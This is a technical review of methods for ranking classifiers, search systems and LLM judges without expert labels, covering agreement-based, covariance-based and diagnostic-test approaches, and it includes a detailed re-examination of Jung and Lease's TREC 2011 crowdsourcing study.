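Early studies all used the same few TREC years, and it seemed that blind methods would always underrate the best systems. *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation* (Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2010) compared four blind methods on sixteen TREC datasets, including searches of blogs, legal documents and genomics papers. Random sampling was the best method on nine datasets, and its tau ranged from .44 to .74 across all sixteen. No method exceeded .75 on any dataset, far below the .9 that many researchers treat as a pass.

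The place that random sampling gave to the truly best run varied enormously:

| Dataset | Runs | Tau | Human work behind the best run | Estimated place of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 | 73 | .44 | Four people judged documents for over 100 hours | 57th |
| TREC-8 | 129 | .54 | A great deal | 113th |
| Terabyte 2006 (web pages) | 80 | .52 | None | 20th |
| Cross-language 2001 | 47 | .70 | None | 2nd |
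| Genomics 2007 | 66 | .56 | Queries reworded by hand | 1st |

Tau was almost the same for TREC-8 and Genomics 2007, yet an evaluator who relied on the estimate would have picked the best run in one case and nearly the worst in the other. Hauff and colleagues conclude that how badly the best runs are misranked depends on the dataset, and that the error grows with the amount of human work behind those runs. People found relevant documents that no program found, and the sampled labels counted most of these as irrelevant. This explains the worst cases, but probably not all of them, because in the three Terabyte years the best run was fully automatic and sampling still placed it 30th of 70, 32nd of 58 and 20th of 80.

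Among classifiers, the equivalent of a run with human help would be an entry built quite differently from the rest, such as the only one to use a much stronger model. Blind scores are least reliable for such an entry, although it may be the one the evaluator most wants to find.

Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, tested the main methods on two TREC datasets and three from NTCIR, a similar series of shared evaluations based in Japan. The simplest method counted how many runs returned each document in their top 30 and treated the 30% of documents with the highest counts as relevant. It did as well as any other, with an average tau of .73 or .76, depending on the metric, compared with .74 and .75 for random sampling. Methods that also used a document's position in each run did no better.

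Sakai and Lin saw no serious underrating of the best runs, and suggest that their datasets may have lacked novel runs. They suspect that counting works better once an evaluation has matured and the teams have settled on similar techniques. When the counted labels showed a statistically significant difference between two teams, tests on the human labels confirmed it in 68% to 81% of cases on the TREC data and in 82% to 100% on the NTCIR data.

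The NTCIR figures may be too favourable, because NTCIR shows its human assessors the documents in order of how many runs returned them, which might lead assessors to favour the popular ones. TREC sorts them by document number. Sakai and Lin say it is an open question whether the order biases the assessors, but they found that popular documents were more likely to be relevant in the TREC data too. NTCIR has since made modest use of such estimates, giving teams a forecast of the ranking right after they submit their runs. In one earlier round, teams had waited four months for the official results.

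In *Cheap IR Evaluation*, Roitero (2020) reviewed 17 variants of these methods from 2001 to 2010 and concluded that their accuracy is rather limited and that they often fail to beat the original random labels significantly.

### Removing near-duplicates and other remedies

Since shared mistakes distort the ranking, one remedy is to avoid scoring similar systems against one another. TREC teams often submit several runs that differ only in a setting or two, so *Using the structure of overlap between search results to rank retrieval systems* (Spoerri, 2007) keeps one run per team. It puts the runs into random groups of five, with each run appearing in five groups. For each run in a group, it calculates the percentage of the run's documents that no other run in the group found and subtracts the percentage that all five found. The lower the result, the better the run should be.

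On four years of TREC, Spearman's rho between Spoerri's ranking and the official one was between .62 and .96, far better than earlier methods had achieved. The best runs also came out near the top, although the order within the top ten was unreliable. However, Spoerri used the expert labels to pick each team's best run, which an evaluator without experts could not do. He also left out manual runs, which blind methods underrate most. When Sakai and Lin instead kept the first run from each team by file name, the method's average tau was only .43 or .41, depending on the metric, and on one dataset it was about zero. Hauff and colleagues applied the method to all runs and found that it did worse than random sampling on most datasets.

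Sakai and Lin also measured how removing near-duplicates affects the simpler methods, by ranking the same teams once with every run contributing to the counts and once with only one run per team. The average tau of the counting method fell from .74 to .71 on one metric and from .77 to .70 on the other. Ranking by average similarity fell further, from .79 to .58 on the second metric. The effect varied between datasets, and the counting method improved from .54 to .69 on one TREC set. Each dataset had only 9 to 16 teams, so these differences are uncertain, but they don't suggest that deleting duplicates is a safe default. Using fewer runs leaves fewer votes on each document, which makes the labels noisier.

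The invented classifiers show a second cost. If the evaluator removes two of the three copies, only the 95% classifier and one 60% classifier remain. They agree with each other on 59% of examples, so both score .59 and tie. Blind scoring needs at least three classifiers that make their mistakes separately. Suppose that the original four are joined by two more that are each 80% accurate, with errors independent of all the others:

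| Classifier | Mean agreement with all three copies present | Mean agreement with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate | .66 | .71 |
| 80% accurate (each of two) | .63 | .67 |
| 60% accurate (the copies) | .74 | .57 |

Removing the extra copies now moves the worst classifier from first place to last and puts the rest in the right order.

Copies are hard to recognise in practice. High agreement is not enough to identify them, because two classifiers that are each 95% accurate agree on about 90% of examples even if their errors are independent. A rule that deleted one of every pair agreeing that often would remove good classifiers along with the duplicates. Shared origins are a better guide, such as the same team, training data or base model. An evaluator can also exclude duplicates from the vote but keep them in the ranking, so that every candidate still gets a score.

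Another option is to give more weight to systems that are likely to be both unusual and good. Carterette and Allan used a blind method that estimated each document's relevance from where the runs ranked it. Its tau was between .36 and .59 across six TREC years. Weighting the manual runs 8 to 16 times as heavily as the automatic ones raised tau to between .62 and .69. This worked because they already knew that manual runs tend to find relevant documents that automatic runs miss. If the unusual systems had been unusually bad, the same weights would have made the ranking worse.

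Hauff and colleagues looked instead for topics on which agreement is most trustworthy. Using the expert labels, they picked subsets of topics that raised the tau of random sampling by 14% to 60%, to between .58 and .87. They then tried to find good subsets without expert labels by choosing easy topics, on which most systems retrieve the relevant documents and popularity should therefore be close to relevance. They estimated which topics were easy from the similarity of the systems' results. Ranking the runs on the ten topics that seemed easiest improved tau on nine of the sixteen datasets and lowered it on the other seven.

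## Inferring error rates from patterns of agreement

Mean agreement gives a match with a poor classifier as much weight as a match with a good one. Giving more weight to agreement with good classifiers would be better, but the evaluator doesn't know which ones are good. Under some conditions, the evaluator can infer this from the agreement rates of all pairs of classifiers.

Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, their errors are independent, and half of the test set is positive. The first agrees with the second on 74% of examples and with the third on 58%, while the second and third agree on 56%. Each classifier's mean agreement with the other two is 66%, 65% and 57%, respectively, which barely separates the first two. Yet the three pairwise rates are enough to recover all three accuracies exactly.

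### Diagnostic tests without a gold standard

Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating such tests used no well-defined gold standard. Researchers often compare a new test with an established one that they assume is never wrong, so the established test's mistakes count against the new one.

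*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) estimates the error rates of two diagnostic tests together. Giving both tests to one group of people leaves five unknowns: the recall and specificity of each test, and the share of people who have the disease. The data are the shares of people with each of the four possible pairs of results. These shares add up to 1, so only three are independent, too few to determine the five unknowns.

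Adding tests or groups changes the count. Hui and Walter assume that the tests have the same error rates in every group, so a second group adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own share of sick people:

| Tests | Groups | Independent numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

In general, R tests on S groups give (2^R − 1) × S numbers for estimating 2R + S unknowns, so there are enough numbers if S is at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1). Two tests need two groups, and three tests need only one. This assumes the tests are conditionally independent, since dependence between them would add unknowns. With two tests, the two groups must also have different shares of sick people, or the second group repeats the first one's numbers.

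Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, with results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second were sick, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium researchers had also tried both tests on 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, and among them Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. The two sets of miss rates agree to within their standard errors, which are 0.6 to 0.9 points, but they put the tests in opposite orders. The check therefore supports the estimated scores but doesn't show whether the method ranks the tests correctly.

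An evaluator of classifiers could use two sources of posts as the groups, such as randomly chosen posts and posts that users have reported. The assumption that error rates are equal in both groups would be the weak point, since reported posts may be easier or harder to judge than random ones.

### Ranking classifiers from their covariances

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple way to rank any number of classifiers on one test set. The method codes each answer as +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The covariance of two classifiers is the average, over all examples, of the first one's deviation from its mean answer times the second one's deviation from its mean answer. It is above zero if they tend to answer "positive" on the same examples.

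Let π be a classifier's balanced accuracy and call 2π − 1 its edge, which is 0 for a coin flip, 1 for a perfect classifier and negative for one that is worse than chance. The argument then has three steps:

1. A classifier's mean answer is 2 × recall − 1 on the positives and 1 − 2 × specificity on the negatives. The difference between the two is 2 × (recall + specificity − 1), or twice its edge.
2. If two classifiers are conditionally independent, their covariance is zero among the positives alone and among the negatives alone. Over the whole test set they covary only because both change their mean answer between positives and negatives.
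3. With a share p of positives, that covariance is p(1 − p) times the product of the two differences. So

covariance of i and j = 4p(1 − p) × edge of i × edge of j

The first factor is the same for every pair, and it equals 1 when half the examples are positive. In the example the edges are .8, .6 and .2, so the covariances are .8 × .6 = .48, .8 × .2 = .16 and .6 × .2 = .12. An evaluator can recover the edges from the covariances alone. Multiplying the two covariances that involve the first classifier and dividing by the third gives .48 × .16 / .12 = .64, the square of its edge. Its edge is therefore .8 and its balanced accuracy .9. The same calculation gives squared edges of .36 and .04 for the other two classifiers, so their balanced accuracies are .8 and .6.

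With more classifiers there are more covariances than unknowns. Ten classifiers give 45 covariances, which will not all fit exactly because of sampling error. Parisi and colleagues put the covariances in a matrix, a table with a row and a column for each classifier. Apart from the diagonal, every entry is a number for the row times a number for the column, as in a "rank-one" matrix. The leading eigenvector is the list of numbers whose products come closest to reproducing the matrix, and these numbers are proportional to the edges. For the three classifiers here, they are .78, .59 and .20. Sorting them ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy.

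The diagonal holds each classifier's variance, which doesn't follow the pattern, so it has to be replaced. Parisi and colleagues take logarithms, which turn each product into a sum, and find the values that best fit all the pairs. They use these values to fill in the diagonal before calculating the eigenvector.

### Why the sign is undetermined

Multiplying two negative edges gives the same result as multiplying two positive ones. Classifiers with balanced accuracies of .1, .2 and .4 therefore have the same covariances as those with .9, .8 and .6, and the evaluator cannot tell from the outputs which set they have. The two sets rank the classifiers in opposite orders. Hui and Walter's equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which the sick and healthy groups are swapped and each test's accuracy becomes its error rate.

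Parisi and colleagues choose between the two by assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance. This assumption is usually safe, but perhaps not for subtle rule violations that many classifiers confuse with harmless posts. "Better than chance" refers to balanced accuracy here, so a classifier that finds only 30% of violations still qualifies if it flags fewer than 30% of harmless posts.

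The mirror image can disappear when there are more than two possible answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, assume that a language model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. They prove that with at least three options and three conditionally independent models whose accuracies differ from chance, agreement determines every model's accuracy, even if all of them do worse than random guessing. A model that does worse than chance spreads its answers over several wrong options, which produces a different pattern of agreement from a model that does better than chance. The proof doesn't cover questions where models pick one wrong option more often than the others.

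Rozza and colleagues estimated the accuracies of nine small language models from their agreement and used the estimates to weight the models' votes on 1,560 questions. The weighted vote was 76.9% correct, about as accurate as a vote with weights based on the true answers and two percentage points better than the best single model. But a weighted vote can do well even if the estimates put some of the models in the wrong order, so this result doesn't show that the ranking was correct.

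### How well the method picks the best classifier

Parisi and colleagues first simulated 100 classifiers with independent errors on 600 examples. The balanced accuracies were spread evenly between .3 and .8, so about 40 were worse than chance. The method ranked the best classifier first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

They then trained 33 standard machine-learning classifiers on each of 17 real datasets, with topics ranging from breast cancer to share prices and the Enron emails. They repeated the training many times on different samples and noted the true rank of the classifier that the method put first:

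| Median true rank of the classifier ranked first | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 |

A classifier chosen at random would have had a median rank of 17, so the method was useful for selecting a classifier. These figures show little about how well the method ordered the other 32.

Parisi and colleagues also used the true labels to measure how far each dataset departed from conditional independence. In the ten datasets with the smallest departures, the median rank was always between 1 and 3. In the other seven it ranged from 2 to 8, and was worse than 3 in four of them. Other differences between the datasets may explain part of this, since most of the seven were small standard datasets, on which the classifiers shared most of their training data and the test sets had at most 300 examples.

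### Rare categories and confidence scores

If positives are rare, the factor 4p(1 − p) shrinks every covariance by the same proportion, which changes the estimated scores but not the order of the classifiers. With 10% positives the factor is .36, and an evaluator who wrongly assumed a balanced test set would estimate balanced accuracies of .74, .68 and .56 instead of .9, .8 and .6.

Random variation also becomes a bigger problem, because it shrinks less than the covariances do. At the Bluesky rate of 2.7% unsafe posts, the evaluator needs about 60 times as many examples as on a balanced test set to measure the smallest of the three covariances with the same relative precision. Those examples need no labels, so collecting enough of them may be feasible.

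The share of positives can be estimated from the classifiers' outputs too, by looking at three classifiers at once. Take the average product of all three deviations, T. Under conditional independence, with b the share of positives minus the share of negatives,

T = −2b(1 − b²) × the product of the three edges

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels the edges and leaves 4b²/(1 − b²), so the evaluator can solve for b. In the example with 10% positives, T is .055 and the ratio is 7.11, so b² is 7.11/11.11 = .64 and b is −.8, the correct value. (The sign of T determines the sign of b if most classifiers beat chance.) The evaluator can then calculate each classifier's recall and specificity. The calculation uses seven numbers (three mean answers, three covariances and T) to find seven unknowns, as in the table of diagnostic tests.

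Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky (2019), in *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Classification Predictions*, extended the method from yes-or-no answers to confidence scores. Their version, SUMMA, ranks all N examples by each classifier's confidence, with rank 1 for the example most likely to be positive. Let Δ be the average rank of the negatives minus the average rank of the positives. Then AUC = ½ + Δ/N, and if the rankings are conditionally independent, the covariance of two classifiers' ranks is p(1 − p) × Δ_i × Δ_j. This is the same pattern as before, so the leading eigenvector ranks the classifiers by AUC, and the evaluator does not have to choose a threshold for each one. At least three classifiers must be better than chance, because the covariance of any pair that includes a random guesser is zero.

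In simulations with 30 classifiers and 1,000 examples, half of them positive, the estimated AUCs correlated at .95 with the true ones. The correlation fell to about .57 with only 30 examples and to about .87 with only five classifiers. It also fell when fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the examples were positive.

Ahsen and colleagues also tried SUMMA on a public competition in which 11 teams predicted which of 200 genes a particular protein controls. Laboratory experiments had identified 53 such genes. The estimated AUCs correlated with the true AUCs at .96. The teams had no labelled training data and relied on different biological reasoning, which Ahsen and colleagues think kept their errors nearly independent. On five standard datasets, where they trained all the classifiers on the same data, the correlations were lower but still above .75. All of these correlations are between scores,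 so a few very weak classifiers can inflate them.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

The calculation with three classifiers is very sensitive to shared mistakes. Suppose their true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%. If the last two are independent, both are wrong on 8% of examples. If they are instead both wrong on 10%, their covariance rises from .12 to .20, and the evaluator would estimate accuracies of 81%, 89% and 63%. The best classifier falls to second place once the other two are both wrong on more than 9% of examples.

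Chance can have the same effect. With 600 examples, the standard error of the smallest covariance is about .04, and an overestimate of that size is enough to make the first two classifiers tie. Using more classifiers helps with both problems because each covariance then matters less.

Additional classifiers don't help if they also share mistakes. In the previous section, a classifier with 95% accuracy ranked last on mean agreement because the other three were identical copies with 60% accuracy. The covariance method fails in the same way. The copies have a covariance of 1 with one another and .18 with the best classifier, so the method estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the best classifier 59%.

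Parisi and colleagues analysed a less extreme case, in which a group of classifiers, which they call a cartel, all try to predict something other than the true label. The matrix then has rank two, and so has two important eigenvectors. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, one eigenvector has nonzero entries only for cartel members, and the other only for the remaining classifiers. The remaining classifiers determine the ranking if the sum of their squared edges is larger than the cartel's, where a cartel member's edge measures how well it predicts the cartel's target. In the simulations, the method did as well when 33 of the 100 classifiers formed a cartel as when there was no cartel.

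But a small cartel can outrank a larger group of honest classifiers if its members agree closely enough. Ten honest classifiers with a balanced accuracy of 70% have squared edges that sum to 10 × .16 = 1.6. For three near-copies that match their common target 95% of the time, the sum is 3 × .81 = 2.43. The ranking would then put the three near-copies on top, even if their target were useless. Ahsen and colleagues suggest identifying groups of correlated classifiers and averaging the predictions within each group before running SUMMA, but leave the method for finding the groups to later work.

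Examples that are hard for everyone also create shared mistakes. Item response models allow for this by giving each labeller an ability and each example a difficulty. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) fits several of these models with and without the true labels. The two sets of ability estimates were highly correlated on every dataset except CIFAR10N, a collection of crowd-labelled photographs. The difficulty estimates were less reliable.

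### Repeated judgments from one language model

Evaluators often ask a language model the same question several times and treat the answers as separate votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested whether such votes are conditionally independent. Seven language models judged whether 250 responses to reasoning questions matched the correct answer, and human annotators had judged the same responses. Each model judged each response ten times under three prompts. The responses came from an easier benchmark, where half were correct, and a harder one, giving 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

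The votes were far from independent. If ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same response, N votes are worth N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. On the easier benchmark ρ was between .50 and .93, so ten votes were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent votes. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many votes the evaluator collects.

The usual model, which like Dawid and Skene's treats the votes as independent, underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings, typically by 31 points. A judge that gives the same answer ten times counts as reliable under this model, even if the answer is wrong.

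Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a beta-binomial model, in which each response has its own probability of being accepted. These probabilities vary around one average for correct responses and another for incorrect ones. The typical error in the estimated total error rate fell to 13 points. On the easier benchmark, the model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted responses contained the value based on human labels in 19 of 21 settings, compared with none for the usual model.

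The new model has four unknowns: the share of correct responses, the two error rates and ρ. Four votes per response provide four independent numbers, but these don't always determine the unknowns uniquely. Suppose half the responses are correct, the judge wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and ρ is .50. The expected pattern of four votes would be the same if 25% of the responses were correct, the error rates were 38% and 5%, and ρ were .71. Five votes are enough for almost all parameter values.

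Zhang and Martinez used the fitted model to rank the responses by how likely they were to be correct. They did not rank the judges, but the results depended on the judge's edge in much the same way as a ranking of classifiers would:

| Judge's edge | Settings | Average AUC of the ranking of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Below .2 | 14 | .484 |
| .2 to .5 | 5 | .701 |
| .5 to .8 | 13 | .851 |
| Above .8 | 10 | .963 |

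The model assumes a positive edge, so it reversed the order in the seven settings where the edge was zero or negative, with an average AUC of .368. In all seven, the judge was working on the harder benchmark without seeing the correct answer.

Expert labels can correct this, but in these settings they did so only partly. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels of 10% of the responses, the average error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 27 points to 4, but the AUC rose only to .406, so the order was still reversed. In a simulation where the judge's edge was −.30, labelling 10% raised the AUC from .27 to .72. The simulation had 50 labelled responses, while the real settings had about ten each, which is probably too few to tell reliably whether a weak judge's edge is positive or negative. Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating the judge's edge on a small labelled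 sample before relying on such a model.

### Detecting violated assumptions without labels

Since the ranking depends on conditional independence, it would be useful to test for it without labels. With four or more classifiers this is partly possible. For any four, the formula for covariances implies that

q₁₂ × q₃₄ = q₁₃ × q₂₄ = q₁₄ × q₂₃

where q₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second classifiers, and so on. Each product contains all four edges once. If the three products differ by more than sampling error, the assumption is false. A large second eigenvalue is a similar warning. (An eigenvalue measures how much of the matrix its eigenvector accounts for.)

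Such warnings are a rough guide. The first eigenvalue accounted for about 37% of the total on two of Parisi and colleagues' datasets, one on water quality and one on shellfish. The classifier that the method ranked first was truly second on the water quality data and eighth on the shellfish data.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, instead looked for impossible results. If three classifiers make independent errors, their scores are the exact solution to a set of equations. If that solution is not a possible set of scores, the errors cannot be independent. Accuracy on a finite test set must be a ratio of whole numbers, so a solution with an unresolved square root also rules out independence. Corrada-Emmanuel used these checks to discard trios on three datasets, and the estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes accurate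 to within 1%.

The test has what Corrada-Emmanuel calls blind spots. In the example with three classifiers, the estimates look plausible but put the wrong classifier first when the 80% and 60% classifiers are wrong together on between 9% and about 13% of examples. Above that range, the estimated accuracy of the 80% classifier exceeds 100%, so the evaluator would know that something was wrong.

The three copies would pass all of these tests. All three products of covariances are .18, and the estimates are possible scores. The four classifiers' outputs have exactly the pattern they would have if the copies were always right and the fourth classifier were 59% accurate, so no calculation on the outputs can distinguish the two cases. Identical outputs would make most evaluators suspicious, but the two cases are also indistinguishable when the copies differ only by random noise.

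Corrada-Emmanuel has since developed an approach that does not assume independence. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) lists every set of scores compatible with the observed answers. Suppose a classifier labels four of ten examples positive and six negative. For any ten examples, there are 286 possible combinations of the numbers of true positives, true negatives and positive examples. Of these, 35 fit the classifier's answers.

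The main use of agreement patterns is to raise an alarm when at least one classifier must have a high error rate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this to language models that grade other models' answers. In the simplest case, two classifiers give different yes-or-no answers on 30% of examples. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those examples, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. This alarm cannot be false, but it doesn't show which classifier is at fault. If both classifiers make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so there is no alarm.

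The published demonstration appears to contain an error. Two graders each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose A, B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel states that, whatever the correct choices were, at least one grader must have been right less than half the time in at least one of the three categories. But if A was correct for 6 pairs, B for 16 and a tie for 3, the published counts allow both graders to be right more than 60% of the time in every category. Disagreement can still prove that a grader's accuracy is below some threshold, but proving it for a threshold as low as 50% would take more disagreement than these graders showed.

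Logical consistency alone also cannot rank classifiers, because any one of them could have labelled every item correctly, which would make it the best.

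## Crowd-based and blind estimates tested on ten classifiers from TREC 2011

In an early direct test in 2012, Jung and Lease compared crowd labels and blind methods on the same ten classifiers. The classifiers date from 2011, well before large language models, but the study is still worth examining because it reports enough numbers for readers to check its conclusion that evaluation can be reliable without expert labels.

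### Classifiers built from the same crowd votes

The ten classifiers were entries to TREC's 2011 Crowdsourcing Track. Each team had to label 16,758 pairs of a search topic and a document as relevant or not relevant. One entrant, Carpenter (2011), explains in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* that the data contained only identification numbers for topics and documents, along with 75,875 labels from Mechanical Turk workers, or about 4.5 per pair. The teams also had NIST's expert labels for another 2,275 pairs to use for tuning.

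Each "classifier" was therefore a method for merging crowd labels. The methods described in NIST's *Runs* include one that filtered out workers who seemed to answer at random, one that used a network algorithm to estimate how trustworthy each worker was, and several variants of the Dawid–Skene method.

The entries are an unusual test for blind evaluation because all ten used the same votes, so where most workers misjudged a document, most of the classifiers probably did too. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that the predictions of candidate classifiers are likely to be correlated in any case, and here the task almost guaranteed it. The votes were also poor. Of the 16 workers whose behaviour Carpenter plotted, the two with the most labels always answered "relevant" and always answered "not relevant", respectively. Those two supplied 10,693 labels, about an eighth of the total.

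Jung and Lease measured the overlap between the sets of documents that the classifiers called relevant. Among nine of the ten classifiers, every pair overlapped by between 45% and 75%. The tenth, C8, overlapped with the others by at most 13%. C8 could have been far better or far worse than the rest, judging by the outputs alone, but Jung and Lease suspected it was far worse.

### Four sets of labels

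The experiment used these labels:

| Source | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The ten classifiers | 16,758 | Input to the blind and supervised methods |
| Crowd workers | 1,906 | Scoring the classifiers directly, or training a merging model |
| University of Waterloo | 1,000 | Expert labels for development |
| NIST | 1,000, half of them relevant | Expert labels for the final test |

These counts come from the paper's table. The text instead gives 2,715 crowd-labelled examples and 1,865 from Waterloo.

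The crowd labels came from a separate task in the same track, in which teams collected their own labels. Four or five teams labelled each example, and Jung and Lease took the majority. The Waterloo labels were probably the work of one person. Jung and Lease cite Mark Smucker's paper "Crowdsourcing with a Crowd of One" for these labels, and NIST, describing Waterloo's entry to the labelling task, attributes all of its labels to one person, who judged some topics more than once because of bugs and misunderstandings. Smucker suggests in the abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* that researchers who need only a few relevance labels may be better off making the judgments themselves.

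### Training a model to merge the classifiers

Jung and Lease could score the classifiers directly on these crowd labels, or use one of the blind methods: majority vote, the Dawid–Skene method (which they call EM, for expectation maximisation), round-robin and random sampling. They also tried a compromise called supervised combine and score, which still builds pseudo-gold labels from the classifiers' answers but uses the crowd-labelled examples to learn how best to merge them. It then scores every classifier on the merged labels, which can cover many more examples than the crowd labelled.

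Naive Bayes is the simplest of these models to follow. From the crowd-labelled examples, the evaluator estimates how often each classifier labels a document "relevant" when it is relevant and when it is not. The ratio of the two rates is the factor by which a "relevant" label should change the odds that the document is relevant. Suppose the estimated rates matched those on the NIST labels. C7 labels 75% of relevant documents and 36% of the others "relevant", so its "relevant" label roughly doubles the odds (.75/.36 = 2.1). C9 labels nearly everything "relevant", so its label raises the odds by only 30% (.91/.70 = 1.3). C8 uses the label more often when the document is not relevant, so its label cuts the odds to about a third (.14/.40 = .35). The evaluator multiplies the starting odds by the ratios for all ten classifiers and labels the document "relevant" if the result is above 1.

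This is the label-updating step of the Dawid–Skene method, with error rates taken from the crowd instead of from the classifiers' agreement, and it also assumes conditional independence. The other supervised models were a linear support vector machine, logistic regression, AdaBoost (which combines many weak rules into a weighted vote) and a majority vote with the threshold adjusted to require 60% of the classifiers to predict "relevant".

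Supervision did not improve the merged labels. Against the NIST labels, all seven merging methods, blind and supervised, were between 67.6% and 69.2% accurate, while C7 alone was 70% accurate. The methods differed mainly in how often they labelled documents relevant. Majority vote had 86% recall and 52% specificity, while EM had 75% recall and 63% specificity. If the classifiers had made their errors independently, majority vote would have caught about 96% of the relevant documents, so the classifiers' tendency to vote alike clearly lowered its recall.

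### Results against the NIST labels

Jung and Lease used the Waterloo labels to choose one method of each type for the final test. Direct scoring did best there, with a tau of about .78 to .92 depending on the metric, while EM ranged from .5 to .9. These are the results on the NIST labels:

| Metric | Measure | EM (blind) | Random sampling (blind) | Naive Bayes (crowd-trained) | Direct scoring on crowd labels |
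|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Pearson's r | .91 | .92 | .94 | .90 |
| | Spearman's rho | .69 | .79 | .80 | .78 |
| | Kendall's tau | .60 | .66 | .69 | .68 |
| | Swap rate | 15.6% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| Precision | Pearson's r | .98 | .98 | .98 | .96 |
| | Spearman's rho | .80 | .84 | .84 | .90 |
| | Kendall's tau | .68 | .69 | .72 | .86 |
| | Swap rate | 11.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
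| Recall | Pearson's r | .99 | .99 | .98 | .98 |
| | Spearman's rho | .83 | .80 | .80 | .77 |
| | Kendall's tau | .72 | .71 | .69 | .70 |
| | Swap rate | 8.9% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Specificity | Pearson's r | .54 | .59 | .66 | .67 |
| | Spearman's rho | .29 | .32 | .34 | .46 |
| | Kendall's tau | .31 | .33 | .35 | .43 |
| | Swap rate | 24.4% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 20.0% |

On accuracy, precision and recall, r was between .90 and .99 and tau was between .60 and .86. No method reached a tau of .9 on any metric.

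Ten classifiers make 45 pairs, so each reversed pair adds 2.2 points to the swap rate. On precision, direct scoring reversed one pair and the blind methods each reversed five. On specificity, direct scoring reversed nine pairs and the blind methods reversed 11. Crowd labels helped little on accuracy and recall. Direct scoring and random sampling each reversed six pairs on accuracy, and EM had a slightly higher tau than direct scoring on recall. Naive Bayes was always within one reversed pair of the better blind method, so the crowd labels were more useful for scoring the classifiers than for training a model to merge them. The crowd labels did not improve the estimated scores much either, and direct scoring had the lowest r on accuracy and precision.

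Jung and Lease write that sampling, naive Bayes and direct scoring all achieved significantly higher rank correlations than EM, but in their table EM has the highest rho and tau for recall. The significance tests are also doubtful. The table marks sampling's tau of .66 on accuracy as better than EM's .60 at 99% confidence. With ten classifiers, Hotelling's test could give that result only if the two methods' rankings had a correlation of at least .99 with each other. Two different rankings of ten classifiers can't be that close, since a single extra tie lowers tau-b to .989. Jung and Lease may have used a larger number, such as the number of documents, as the sample size.

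The swap rates are also approximate. Significance testing on the NIST labels leaves 11 of the 45 pairs tied on accuracy. If direct scoring reversed six of the other 34, its tau-b could be at most .65, but the table gives .68. A difference of one or two pairs between methods therefore means little.

### How much C8 contributes

C8 was 37% accurate on a test set where guessing would give 50%. Its developers may have swapped the two categories by mistake, since reversing all its answers would raise its accuracy to 63% on the NIST labels and from 29% to 71% on the Waterloo labels. Such an entry can inflate Pearson's r, as the invented classifier H did.

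The NIST scores make it possible to check how much. Imagine an estimate that identifies C8 as bad and gives the other nine classifiers identical scores:

| Metric | C8 | Average of the other nine | r of the estimate that only identifies C8 | r of Jung and Lease's four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .37 | .65 | .85 | .90 to .94 |
| Precision | .25 | .62 | .92 | .96 to .98 |
| Recall | .14 | .81 | .97 | .98 to .99 |
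| Specificity | .60 | .49 | −.23 | .54 to .67 |

This useless estimate does nearly as well as the real ones on the first three metrics, so the high values of r are mostly evidence that the methods identified C8. Even its tau-b on accuracy is .51, not far below EM's .60.

C8 also helps to explain the poor results on specificity. It rarely answered "relevant", so its specificity on the NIST labels was among the best, even though most of its other scores were very poor. EM gave last place to one of the classifiers tied for second on specificity, probably C8. If so, misplacing C8 accounts for four of EM's 11 reversed pairs.

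The non-relevant documents were difficult as well. Carpenter notes that the collection consisted entirely of documents that search systems had returned as relevant, so at least one system had already misjudged each non-relevant one. The crowd workers' specificity varied especially widely. Average specificity across the ten classifiers was .50 on the NIST labels, no better than a coin flip. Agreement among classifiers on the non-relevant documents then gives almost no information about which of them is right. This can't be the whole explanation, because r was still only between .50 and .67 on the Waterloo labels, where average specificity was .63.

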